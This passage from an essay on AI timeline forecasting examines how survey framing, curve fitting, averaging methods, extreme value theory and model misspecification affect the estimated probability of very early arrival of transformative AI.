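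Asking about occupations instead of tasks has a much larger effect. It moves the median 10% date from 5 years away to 40, although HLMI and FAOL are nearly the same milestone. Respondents in the FAOL group first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. This may have reminded them of obstacles that the HLMI group overlooked. It may also have made them focus on one job that is hard to automate, on physical work, or on whether employers would adopt the machines, which both groups were told to ignore.

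Estimates of small probabilities may be especially sensitive to how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which members of the public estimated the risk of human extinction from AI. The median answer was 5% when respondents were asked for a percentage, but one in 15 million when they were asked for odds of one in some number and given examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning. AI researchers are more used to numbers, and their answers may vary less, but the study is a good reason not to treat a survey's 10% as a precise measurement of belief.

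### From three points to a curve

Suppose one respondent gave the median HLMI answers of 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution, which starts at zero and has a long right tail. It has two adjustable numbers, shape and scale, so it can match two of the answers exactly but usually not all three.

The curve fits this respondent well. With a shape of 1.5 and a median of 20 years, it gives 10.2% at 5 years and 88.4% at 50. It also gives about 24% at 10 years, a date this respondent never considered. Among respondents who did consider that date, the median answer was 10%.

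Now take an invented respondent who thinks that HLMI might come almost at once if current methods are enough, and otherwise will take decades. This person gives 10% at 2 years, 50% at 20 and 90% at 30. The researchers chose the curve that minimised

(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)²

where each p is a probability from the respondent and each q is the curve's value at the same date. The best gamma curve passes through the last two points and gives practically zero at two years. Losing the whole 10% adds only 0.1², or 0.01, to the total error, and any curve that comes closer to it misses the other points by more. The fitted 10% date is about twelve and a half years away instead of two.

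Adamczewski found this problem in real answers. In the worst fits, the curve matched two points and completely missed the third, which was always the 10% or 90% point. He judged more than 15% of the fits extremely poor. The fit missed one respondent's 10% point by a factor of 13 in the odds, enough to turn 10% into either 59% or 0.8%, depending on the direction of the error.

Adamczewski tried a measure of error that penalises such misses more heavily, and then a more flexible family of curves that passes through all three points. Neither changed the combined forecast much. He suggests this is because most of the original fits were acceptable, though he admits he doesn't fully understand it. Even if the fitting erased a stated 10% for 15% of respondents, all at the same date, the average at that date would fall by only 1.5 percentage points. In reality their dates differ, and some errors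 go the other way.

The choice of curve is a serious problem for studying individual forecasts but has little effect on the published 10% date. It could matter more for earlier dates, because people who gave dates provided no point below 10%, so the curve alone determines their probability for the first year or two. For a respondent who gave the median answers, the gamma curve gives a 1% chance of HLMI in the first year, while a lognormal curve through the same 10% and 50% points gives 0.3%.

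### Averaging the curves

Grace and colleagues combined the curves by taking the mean probability at each date. This produced the published 10% dates of 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

Those dates are earlier than the ones a typical respondent gave. Counting from 2023, respondents asked for dates gave a median 10% date of 2028 for HLMI, while among those asked for probabilities, the median first reached 10% for 2033. For FAOL, the corresponding years were 2063 and 2073, both more than 25 years after the published date.

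A minority of respondents who gave high early probabilities accounts for the difference. The mean chance of FAOL within ten years was 6%, but at least half of respondents said 0%, so the others must have averaged at least 12%. For HLMI, the mean was 18% and the median was 10%. As with a weighted average of models, a published average of 10% can come mostly from the few highest forecasts.

With medians instead of means, Adamczewski got later dates at the start of the curve and earlier dates at the end, for every milestone he plotted. His preferred summary uses medians and also combines the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight:

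| Forecast | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The same survey and respondents can produce a 20% date of 2031 or 2048. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that combining the two questions is an improvement, and has very low confidence that using the median is one. He chose the median partly for convenience, because taking the median probability at each date gives the same curve as taking the median date at each probability.

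He argues for combining the questions partly because of how articles report the survey. Of twenty articles that cited it, six gave a date only for HLMI, one gave dates for both HLMI and FAOL, and thirteen gave neither. People who know the survey only from such articles have probably seen only the earlier of its two early tails, the one for HLMI.

A single curve also doesn't show how much the experts disagree. For the combined milestone in 2048, the median probability is 20%, but a quarter of the experts gave less than 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, the answers cluster near zero and near certainty. The narrow 95% confidence band around the average in the published graphs represents only the uncertainty about the average that comes from surveying a limited number of people. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover nearly the whole graph.

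### What should two people's forecasts add up to?

Suppose one expert gives a 0.1% chance of arrival by some date and another gives 10%. The mean is 5.05%, and so is the median, because the median of two numbers is their midpoint.

Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 10% corresponds to odds of 1/9 and 0.1% to odds of 1/999. To combine n forecasts, these forecasters multiply the odds, take the nth root, and convert the result back into a probability. For forecasts of 10% and 0.1%, the combined odds are √(1/9 × 1/999), or about 0.0105, which is a probability of 1.0%.

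| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1%, 10% | 5.05% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
| 0%, 10% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.1%, 0.1%, 10% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.1%, 10%, 10% | 6.7% | 10% | 2.3% |

Between the first two rows, the sceptical expert's probability falls by a factor of ten. The mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls by more than two thirds. Whether it should fall depends on why the expert answered 0.1%. If the expert has a good reason to rule out early arrival, the mean gives that answer too little weight and overstates the tail. If the expert is overconfident, one careless answer removes most of the tail under the geometric mean of odds.

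A single extreme answer has little effect on the median, but in a small group the median can jump when one person joins. In the last two rows, the median is either 0.1% or 10%, depending on the third expert's answer.

Adamczewski couldn't apply the geometric mean of odds directly, because many respondents gave 0% or 100%, and one such answer determines the result regardless of the others. He tried replacing extreme answers with milder ones, but the result resembled the ordinary mean only when he raised every probability below about 10% to that level and lowered every probability above about 90% to that level. He thought this was far too much adjustment, since the survey had asked people for the dates by which they saw a 10% and a 90% chance. The comparison is especially awkward for the early tail, where a large share of the forecasts are below 10% and would be raised.

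Averaging dates instead of probabilities lets a few very distant dates distort the mean. The mean answer for the 10% date of FAOL was about 508,000 years because a few respondents gave enormous numbers.

### Averaging calibrated forecasts

In calibrated forecasts, events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated, unless one forecast gets all the weight.

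A hypothetical example shows why. Two forecasters judge a long series of events, 30% of which happen. Each forecaster gives a 10% chance to half of the events and a 50% chance to the other half, and each is perfectly calibrated. They use separate evidence, so among events with the same outcome, knowing one forecaster's number doesn't help predict the other's.

When one forecaster says 10%, the odds fall from 3/7 to 1/9, which means that the evidence has multiplied them by 7/27. When both say 10%, the evidence multiplies them by 7/27 twice:

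3/7 × 7/27 × 7/27 = 7/243

That is a probability of 2.8%. The same calculation for the other combinations gives this:

| The two forecasts | Their average | How often the event happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 10% | 2.8% |
| 10% and 50% | 30% | 20.6% |
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 70% |

If two people each forecast 10% because of different reasons for doubt, the combined forecast should be below 10%, but their average is still 10%. Similarly, if they each forecast 50% because of different reasons for confidence, the combined forecast should be above 50%, but the average is still 50%. The median and the geometric mean of odds don't fix this, since they also give 10% when both people say 10%.

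For a timeline, this means that the averaged distribution is too wide if the individual forecasters are calibrated. Its early and late tails would both be too fat, so the milestone would arrive before its 10th percentile less than 10% of the time. The effect grows with disagreement among forecasters, according to the research review *Forecast combinations* (2022). Averaging dates doesn't restore calibration either, according to *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024).

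However, AI researchers are probably not calibrated individually. Some give FAOL by 2100 a probability near zero and others are nearly certain of it, and they can't all have judged the evidence well. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) showed in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that averaging tends to widen distributions, which helps when the individual ones are too narrow. An average of overconfident forecasts can therefore have an early tail that is about right or still too thin. If all the respondents rely on the same few articles and trends, two answers of 10% contain little more evidence than one, so 10% may be the right combined forecast.

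Statisticians can correct an average in several ways, such as trimming extreme forecasts or reshaping the combined curve. But they need a record of similar forecasts and outcomes to know how much to correct, and nobody has such a record for HLMI.

### The LEAP panel

AI Impacts surveyed a large group of people every few years. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a smaller, selected group that researchers have surveyed every month since June 2025. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The researchers also survey 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Panelists explain their answers. Most questions have outcomes that researchers can check, so they should eventually be able to tell which groups forecast well.

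The panel's members disagree a great deal, but the disagreement has little to do with profession. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts gave significantly different answers in only 8% of comparisons, about as often as expected by chance. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the top quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up at least 50% of American sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the bottom quarter expected 10% or less. A pooled forecast from such a panel reflects this disagreement as well as each expert's own uncertainty.

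One question in the LEAP panel's first survey seemed to measure the early tail directly. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. The LEAP researchers initially reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

Readers of the announcement pointed out that panelists had forecast a vote share, not that chance. Panelists had estimated what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. A candidate expected to win 55% of the vote, for example, may have a far higher than 55% chance of winning.

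For a low probability, the difference can be large. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is

0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 15% = 22.5%

which is close to the reported figure. An expert who gives rapid progress a 35% chance, but expects only 60% of the panel to recognise it and 3% to choose it wrongly, arrives at nearly the same number. The 23% could thus represent an early tail much thinner or much fatter than it seems. Some panelists probably misread the question as well and gave their own probability.

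The researchers corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. They defended the design by saying that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, but a vote will give them a result to score. Critics also objected that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress, including robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, and that this might have influenced the answers. One of the researchers replied that panelists could choose "slow" for anything slower too. The same researcher would not use the question to judge extreme possibilities, so it can't serve as a measure of the early tail.

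LEAP's best long-range figures come from a survey in April and May 2026, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The milestone was a commercial AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must do this for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. They then gave dates, assuming this would happen.

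The median expert gave an 80% chance that the milestone arrives this century and, assuming it does, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. The experts' 2050 median leaves out the 20% chance that the milestone doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 0.8 gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and puts the overall median in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

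The published figures don't include a 10% date. They are conditional on the milestone arriving before 2100, and the lowest point is 25%, in 2039. An overall probability of 10% corresponds to 12.5% on that condition. The 10% date is about 2033 if the first 25% is spread evenly between the survey and 2039, and about 2035 if a lognormal curve passes through the 2039 and 2050 points. The two curves differ more in the first few years. By the end of 2028, the even spread gives an overall chance of about 4%, while the lognormal curve gives less than 1%.

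Forecasts can differ greatly depending on who is asked. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters in a survey open to anyone expected AI to surpass people at every cognitive task by 2030. That is twenty years earlier than the LEAP experts' median, even though the milestone is at least as hard. People who seek out a survey about AI progress may know more about the subject than other experts, or they may have joined because they already expected fast progress. The 2030 figure is the median of respondents' median dates, which leaves out each person's uncertainty and so gives no early tail.

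## What can statistics estimate beyond the data?

Timeline models and surveys both get their lowest percentiles by extending a curve past the evidence. Engineers and insurers face a similar problem when they estimate the height of a flood or the cost of a fire worse than any on record. Statisticians have good methods for those estimates, but the methods require conditions that a single arrival date doesn't meet.

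### Events rarer than the record

Suppose a town has measured the highest flood of each year for 100 years. If the years are comparable, next year is as likely as any other to have the highest flood of the 101, so its chance of breaking the record is 1/101, or about 1%. This estimate needs a margin of error because the century may have been unusually wet or dry. According to *Evaluating Probabilities Without Model Risk* (del Castillo and Puig, 2025), the chance of beating the record after n observations is below 3/n with 95% confidence. The town can therefore be 95% confident that next year's chance is below 3%, without knowing the shape of the distribution.

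The record is much less informative about rarer floods. A flood with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 has a 90% chance of not occurring in a century (0.999^100). A flood with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 has a 99% chance of not occurring. A century without such a flood is likely in both cases, so the record hardly helps distinguish two probabilities that differ by a factor of ten.

Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no method can reliably estimate the total probability of outcomes outside the sample to within a small percentage error for every possible distribution, however large the sample. They constructed pairs of distributions that can produce the same sample even though the total probability of the unseen outcomes differs by a factor of 1.4. The error they proved unavoidable is tiny, so estimates may still be good in practice,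 but a guarantee requires an assumption about the tail.

### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory gives a mathematical reason to assume a particular shape for a distribution's tail. Its main tool for this is the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, which concerns the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold. As the threshold rises, the distribution of these excesses approaches a family of curves called the generalised Pareto distribution. This holds for any distribution whose sample maxima, suitably rescaled, settle into a stable pattern as the sample grows, including the normal, lognormal, exponential and Pareto distributions.

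A generalised Pareto distribution has a scale σ and a shape ξ. If u is the threshold and a fraction ζ of observations lie above it, the level that an observation exceeds with a small probability p is

u + (σ/ξ) × ((ζ/p)^ξ − 1)

or u + σ × ln(ζ/p) when ξ is zero. With a negative shape, the distribution has a highest possible value. With a shape of zero, the tail shrinks exponentially, and with a positive shape it shrinks more slowly, like a power law.

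The table shows how far two rare levels are from a threshold that 10% of observations exceed, assuming a scale of 1.

| Shape ξ | 1-in-1,000 level | 1-in-100,000 level |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 0 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 49.5 |

Estimating the shape accurately takes a lot of data. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) gives a formula that implies a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k for k observations above the threshold. With 1,000 observations, 100 of them above the threshold, and a true shape of zero, the estimate will usually fall between −0.2 and 0.2. If the scale were known exactly, that range would put the 1-in-1,000 level anywhere from 3.0 to 7.6 units above the threshold. In practice, errors in the scale can partly offset errors in the shape. In Belzile and Davison's analysis of rainfall in Padua, estimates of extreme rainfall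 stayed fairly steady across thresholds while the shape estimates varied.

In *Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory*, McNeil (1997) analysed 2,156 Danish fires that each cost more than a million kroner. The table gives his estimates of rare losses, in millions of kroner.

| Curve | 1-in-200 loss | 1-in-1,000 loss | 1-in-10,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, all fires | 36 | 82 | 239 |
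| Generalised Pareto, fires above 10 million | 40 | 95 | 306 |
| Generalised Pareto, fires above 4 million | 46 | 147 | 770 |
| Pareto, all fires | 66 | 235 | 1,453 |

About ten fires in the data were at least as large as the 1-in-200 loss, and the two generalised Pareto estimates of that loss differ by 15%. The data probably contain no fire as large as the 1-in-10,000 loss, and the two estimates of that loss differ by a factor of 2.5. With the threshold at 10 million, removing the largest fire lowered the estimated 1-in-1,000 loss from 95 million to 77 million, and adding an invented fire of 350 million raised it to 118 million.

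The method needs many comparable observations because it uses only the few above the threshold. Belzile and Davison suggest having at least 20 above it. The process must also stay the same over time. McNeil adjusted his loss data for inflation, but warned that larger buildings or better fire safety could still produce a trend. Finally, the threshold must be high enough for the theorem to be a good approximation, but the theorem doesn't specify how high. A threshold that is too low includes ordinary events that follow a different curve, while one that is too high leaves too few observations. Bai, Lam and Zhang (2023) point out in *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework for Extreme Event Estimation* that with a small sample, there may be no threshold that avoids both problems.

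Some questions about AI do meet these conditions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied how often a language model would give dangerous chemical or biological information after release, when it receives far more queries than developers can test. They estimated each test query's probability of getting a harmful answer, then fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities on a transformed scale. By extending the line, they used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a lognormal curve fitted to all the test queries. But the researchers could generate as many queries as they liked from the same source.

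### Only one arrival date

Nobody can collect a sample of arrival dates for transformative AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) says that artificial general intelligence "is a one-time event that has not occurred". The theorem describes how excesses over a threshold behave as the threshold rises, but here there are no observations above or below any threshold.

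A Monte Carlo simulation produces thousands of dates, and a statistician could fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the earliest of them. This would give a smoother estimate of the model's 1st percentile than counting runs. But it would only describe the model's output more precisely. If the forecaster's range for the doubling time is wrong, more runs won't correct it. Survey answers have the same limitation, because even a thousand of them are all opinions about one date.

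Another idea is to treat each year as a draw, as Davidson did. AI in 2027 is obviously not another draw from the same process as AI in 1957, so this can't give a reliable bound. If the years were comparable, 70 years of AI research without transformative AI by the end of 2026 would, by the 3/n rule, put the chance for 2027 below about 4% and for two years below about 8%, which would settle much of the argument about early tails.

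### Jumps in AI progress

Extreme value theory might be more useful for the steps on the way to transformative AI. An early arrival probably requires unusually fast progress, which should show up as large jumps in test scores between successive models.

To compare jumps, researchers need a scale that lasts longer than a single test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one score, on which the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes comparing a company's newest model with the company's previous frontier model to check whether it breaks the trend, and counting progress as dangerously fast if it runs at five times the trend for three months. On the combined scale, that would be a gain of about 0.7 units instead of the usual 0.14. With a few hundred comparable jumps,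 a statistician could estimate how often to expect one that large.

Much less data is available. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) collected public measurements for 62 AI systems and found METR time horizons for 26 of them. In order of release, these give at most 25 jumps. If the threshold were set so that a tenth of the jumps exceeded it, only two or three could be used to estimate the shape.

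Some estimates don't require assuming a shape for the tail. If the 25 jumps were comparable and independent, the next one would have a 1/26 chance, or about 4%, of beating the record, and the 95% upper limit on that chance would be 12%. Del Castillo and Puig extend their limit to jumps larger than the record, under a mild condition on how fast the tail shrinks. The limit is inversely proportional to the size of the jump, so it would be 6% for a jump at least twice as large as the record.

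Even these figures probably overstate what the data can support, because the jumps are neither comparable nor independent. Costa found that 52 of 71 quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon programme, so they share tasks and possibly errors. METR has also revised its test. Based on seven systems measured on both versions, each doubling on the old one corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A forecaster who mixed the two versions could mistake the change of test for faster progress and make the early tail too fat. But if AI is speeding up AI research, future jumps will tend to be larger than past ones, and a tail fitted to the past will be too thin. The forecaster would also have to decide how many jumps separate today's AI from the milestone.

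### Three curves through the same two points

Without data on arrivals, a forecaster who has stated a few percentiles usually fills in the rest with a standard curve. Suppose the median is 10 years from now and the 90th percentile is 40 years. Three common curves for waiting times match both numbers exactly:

Lognormal: F(t) = Φ(ln(t/10) / 1.082)

Log-logistic: F(t) = 1 / (1 + (10/t)^1.585)

Weibull: F(t) = 1 − 2^(−(t/10)^0.866)

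Here t is in years and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. All three distributions give a 50% chance of arrival by t = 10, and the constants 1.082, 1.585 and 0.866 set that chance to 90% by t = 40. The chance of arrival within two years is 6.8% under the lognormal, from Φ(−1.488), 7.2% under the log-logistic, from 1/(1 + 12.8), and 15.8% under the Weibull, from 1 − 2^(−0.248).

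| Chance of arrival within | Lognormal | Log-logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| 1 year | 1.7% | 2.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 years | 6.8% | 7.2% | 15.8% |
| 5 years | 26% | 25% | 32% |
| 10 years | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 years | 74% | 75% | 72% |
| 40 years | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The 10th percentile is two and a half years away on the first two curves and less than 14 months away on the Weibull. The first two curves are both assumed to be symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so if the 90th percentile is four times the median, the 10th percentile has to be a quarter of it. This shared assumption explains why their figures match, so the match isn't evidence that the figure is right. The two curves differ more over the first six months, where the log-logistic gives three times the probability of the lognormal.

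Between year 10 and year 40, no two of the curves differ by more than 3.3 percentage points, and nobody can judge questions about AI precisely enough to distinguish 72% from 75%.

Real data from that period would not help much either. In a hypothetical set of comparable technologies with known arrival dates, the lognormal predicts that 73.9% have arrived by year 20, and the Weibull predicts 71.7%. With 100 technologies, the standard error of the observed share is 4.4 points, twice the difference between the curves. The difference would reach two standard errors only with more than 1,600 technologies. Counting arrivals by year 2 would require only 30 to 70 technologies, but those counts would be data on the early tail itself.

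Anyone who chooses a curve also chooses a value for the shape parameter in extreme value theory, usually without noticing. This parameter is the hardest one to estimate. If a statistician works with speed, 1/T, instead of the arrival date T, the earliest arrivals become the largest values. The tail of 1/T has a shape parameter of 0 for the lognormal, 0.63 for the log-logistic and 1.15 for the Weibull.

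The forecaster may still have reasons to prefer one curve, and comparing the hazard rates can help find them. On the Weibull curve, the hazard rate is 9.0% in the first year, 7.5% in the second and 7.0% in the third. On the lognormal, it is 1.7%, 5.3% and 6.9%. If two years pass without an arrival, the two curves give almost the same chance for the third year. They differ in how likely they make an imminent arrival. A forecaster who thinks AI still lacks several necessary abilities should reject the Weibull curve's hazard rate, which is highest today, but one who suspects a company has nearly reached the milestone in private may find it reasonable.

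Curves of AI progress can also fit the same data and diverge afterwards. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to the METR measurements that others had fitted with an exponential. In February 2026, it forecast a plateau in the near future unless another breakthrough came along, while the exponential kept rising. Measurements of newer models can show which forecast was closer, but only the arrival itself can confirm the early tail of an arrival-date forecast.

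### Bounds that assume no curve

A statistician can calculate how large the tail probability could be under any curve that meets some weak condition, without choosing a particular curve. Lam and Mottet (2015), in *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models*, assume only that the density is convex beyond a chosen point. For AI timelines, the density is the probability per year. A convex tail falls steeply at first and then levels off, with no late bumps. All the usual curves have tails like this.

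The method takes three numbers from the part of the distribution that has data: the density at a chosen point, how steeply the density is falling there, and the total probability beyond that point. It then searches all convex tails consistent with those numbers for the one that makes the event most likely. The search is manageable because it only needs to consider tails made of at most three straight segments.

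Lam and Mottet tested the method on 100 samples of 200 observations each, drawn from a lognormal distribution that was not an input to the method. They estimated the probability of a value in each of six intervals, from 4–5 to 9–10.

| | Worst-case bound | Generalised Pareto 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| How often the upper limit covered the truth | 94% to 100% | 37% to 62% |
| Average upper limit compared with the truth, 4–5 | 5 times too high | 2 times too high |
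| Average upper limit compared with the truth, 9–10 | 660 times too high | 30 times too high |

The generalised Pareto estimates were closer on average, but their stated uncertainty was far too small. The worst-case bounds were almost always valid, but at the far end they were more than 100 times too high. An insurer might accept this for a small sample, but such a loose bound gives little idea of the actual risk.

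The condition on the shape can make the bounds much tighter. According to *On Optimization over Tail Distributions* (2017), bounds based only on averages of the data can be very loose, because they allow tails that nobody would expect in practice. Bai and colleagues explain that without a shape condition, the worst case puts all the probability on a few isolated points.

Similar reasoning gives lower and upper bounds on the two-year probability in the timeline example, with the median kept at 10 years and the 90th percentile at 40.

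| Assumption about the density | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50% |
| Rises to a single peak, then falls | 0% | 39% |
| Never falls before year 10 | 0% | 10% |
| Never rises | 10% | 39% |

In the first row, the worst case puts half the probability just before the end of year 2. The third row follows from the shape of the density. If the density never falls before year 10, the first two years hold at most a fifth of that decade's 50%. If it never rises, they hold at least a fifth, and the upper limit comes from the 40% between years 10 and 40, which averages 1.33 points a year. Each year from 2 to 10 must hold at least that much, so those eight years take up at least 10.7 points and leave at most 39.3% for the first two.

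The Weibull curve belongs in the last row. The lognormal and log-logistic belong in the second, because their densities peak after about three and four years, respectively. So without the formulas, a forecaster who accepts a single peak knows only that the two-year probability is between 0% and 39%, which isn't enough to tell whether a stated 10% is too high or too low.

Estimating the chance of arrival within five years narrows the range for the two-year probability considerably. If the forecaster also gives a 25% chance of arrival within five years, and the density has a single peak, the two-year probability can't exceed 10%. With a five-year chance of 32%, as on the Weibull curve, the upper limit is 21%. The lower limit is still zero in both cases. Thinking hard about the next five years therefore improves the early tail more than refining the median or the 90th percentile.

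## What happens to a low percentile if the model is wrong?

A forecaster who fits a lognormal curve can be unsure of its median and spread while unintentionally treating its lognormal shape as certain. If the true curve has a different shape, no choice of median and spread is correct. Statisticians call a model misspecified when none of the possibilities it allows is the true one. Misspecification is especially dangerous for an early tail, because a curve can fit the data well in the middle and still be wrong in the tail.

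### Learning inside a wrong model

In Bayesian statistics, a forecaster starts with a probability for each possible value of an unknown number. When data arrives, the forecaster multiplies each probability by how well that value predicted the data, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If one of the values is true, the probability normally concentrates on it as data accumulates. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under certain conditions and with enough data, a 90% interval also contains the true value about 90% of the time.

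Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied what happens when none of the values a model allows is true. The probability still concentrates on the least wrong values, but it may never settle on one of them. Suppose a forecaster believes that a coin lands heads either 25% or 75% of the time, but it is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 75% by three, and each tail divides them by three. After 100 tosses, one side typically leads by about ten, which gives odds of about 59,000 to 1 in favour of one of the two wrong answers. If the other side later leads by as much, the forecaster becomes just as sure of the other wrong answer.

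"Least bad" has an exact meaning here. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that beliefs shrink to the option with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, if there is only one such option and some technical conditions hold. The divergence is

Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x))

where p(x) is the true probability of outcome x and q(x) is the model's. Rare outcomes have little weight in this sum. If an event has a 1% chance and the model gives it 0.1%, the divergence is 0.014. If it has a 50% chance and the model gives 40%, the divergence is 0.020. So Bayesian updating can favour a model that is wrong about the tail by a factor of ten over one that is slightly wrong about the middle.

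The intervals can also have the wrong width. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of a model that assumes measurements have a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is 3, the model's 90% interval for the average contains the true average only 42% of the time. If the true value is 0.5, the interval contains it 99.9% of the time. Collecting more measurements doesn't help, because the model's interval and the correct one shrink at the same rate.

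A more flexible model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006), the same two statisticians proved a similar result for models with unlimited numbers of parameters. If the truth is still outside the model, beliefs concentrate near the closest option the model allows. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, showed that even this concentration requires extra assumptions.

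### More data, same mistake

Suppose a forecaster has data on how long comparable inventions took and assumes a constant hazard rate. The model then has one unknown number, the average wait, and the data affects it only through the number of inventions and their total waiting time. If the average is ten years, the best estimate of the chance of arrival within two years is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%. Starting from a standard vague prior, the forecaster gets these intervals:

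| Inventions observed | 90% interval for the two-year chance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% to 27% |
| 100 | 15% to 21% |
| 1,000 | 17% to 19% |

Suppose two worlds both have an average wait of ten years. In one, every invention takes between 5 and 15 years, so the true two-year chance is zero. In the other, 40% of inventions take one year and the rest take 16 years, so the true chance is 40%. The forecaster gets the same table in both worlds, so the forecast's early tail is far too fat in the first and far too thin in the second. In both, more data makes the forecaster more confident of the wrong number.

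Anyone who plotted the waiting times for 1,000 inventions would see the model's mistake. No such plot exists for transformative AI, so forecasters have to look for signs of error in the steps leading up to it.

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project found a 1.7-fold speed-up that its August model had not predicted. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues derived the 1.7-fold figure from these numbers, then kept only the simulation runs that matched it. The median date for SAR in these runs was February 2027. The forecast was later when the runs also had to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026.

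This filtering is a form of Bayesian updating, so it has the same weakness. The surviving runs fit best, but they may fit for the wrong reason. For example, they usually assumed that AI already had high research taste in September 2026, whereas a simpler extrapolation gave July or September 2027, depending on how it treated uncertainty in the inputs. The forecasters also looked for faults in the model, but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong.

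### The chance that the argument is unsound

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a way to allow for errors that nobody has found. Let X be the event and A the statement that the argument behind its probability is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A calculation gives only P(X | A), the probability of an event X if the argument A is sound. Suppose a safety report gives a one in a billion chance of catastrophe. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the probability of catastrophe. This makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure, with nearly all of it coming from the possibility of a flaw.

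A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also discuss a safety analysis of an American particle collider, which put the yearly risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion. The argument had about thirty steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Two researchers found and corrected a flaw in the safety argument after the collider had been running for five years.

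Ord and colleagues separate three sources of failure. The background theory may be inadequate, the model may apply the theory badly, or the calculation may contain a mistake. If mistakes in calculation are independent of the other two, the chance that the argument is sound is

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

In the forecast behind *AI 2027*, the interpolation bug was a calculation error, and the fixed rate at which doublings became shorter was a doubtful modelling choice. A failure of theory would be more basic, for example if success on software tasks was a poor guide to the ability to do research. A 7% chance of failure at each of these three levels is enough to give a total chance of about 20%.

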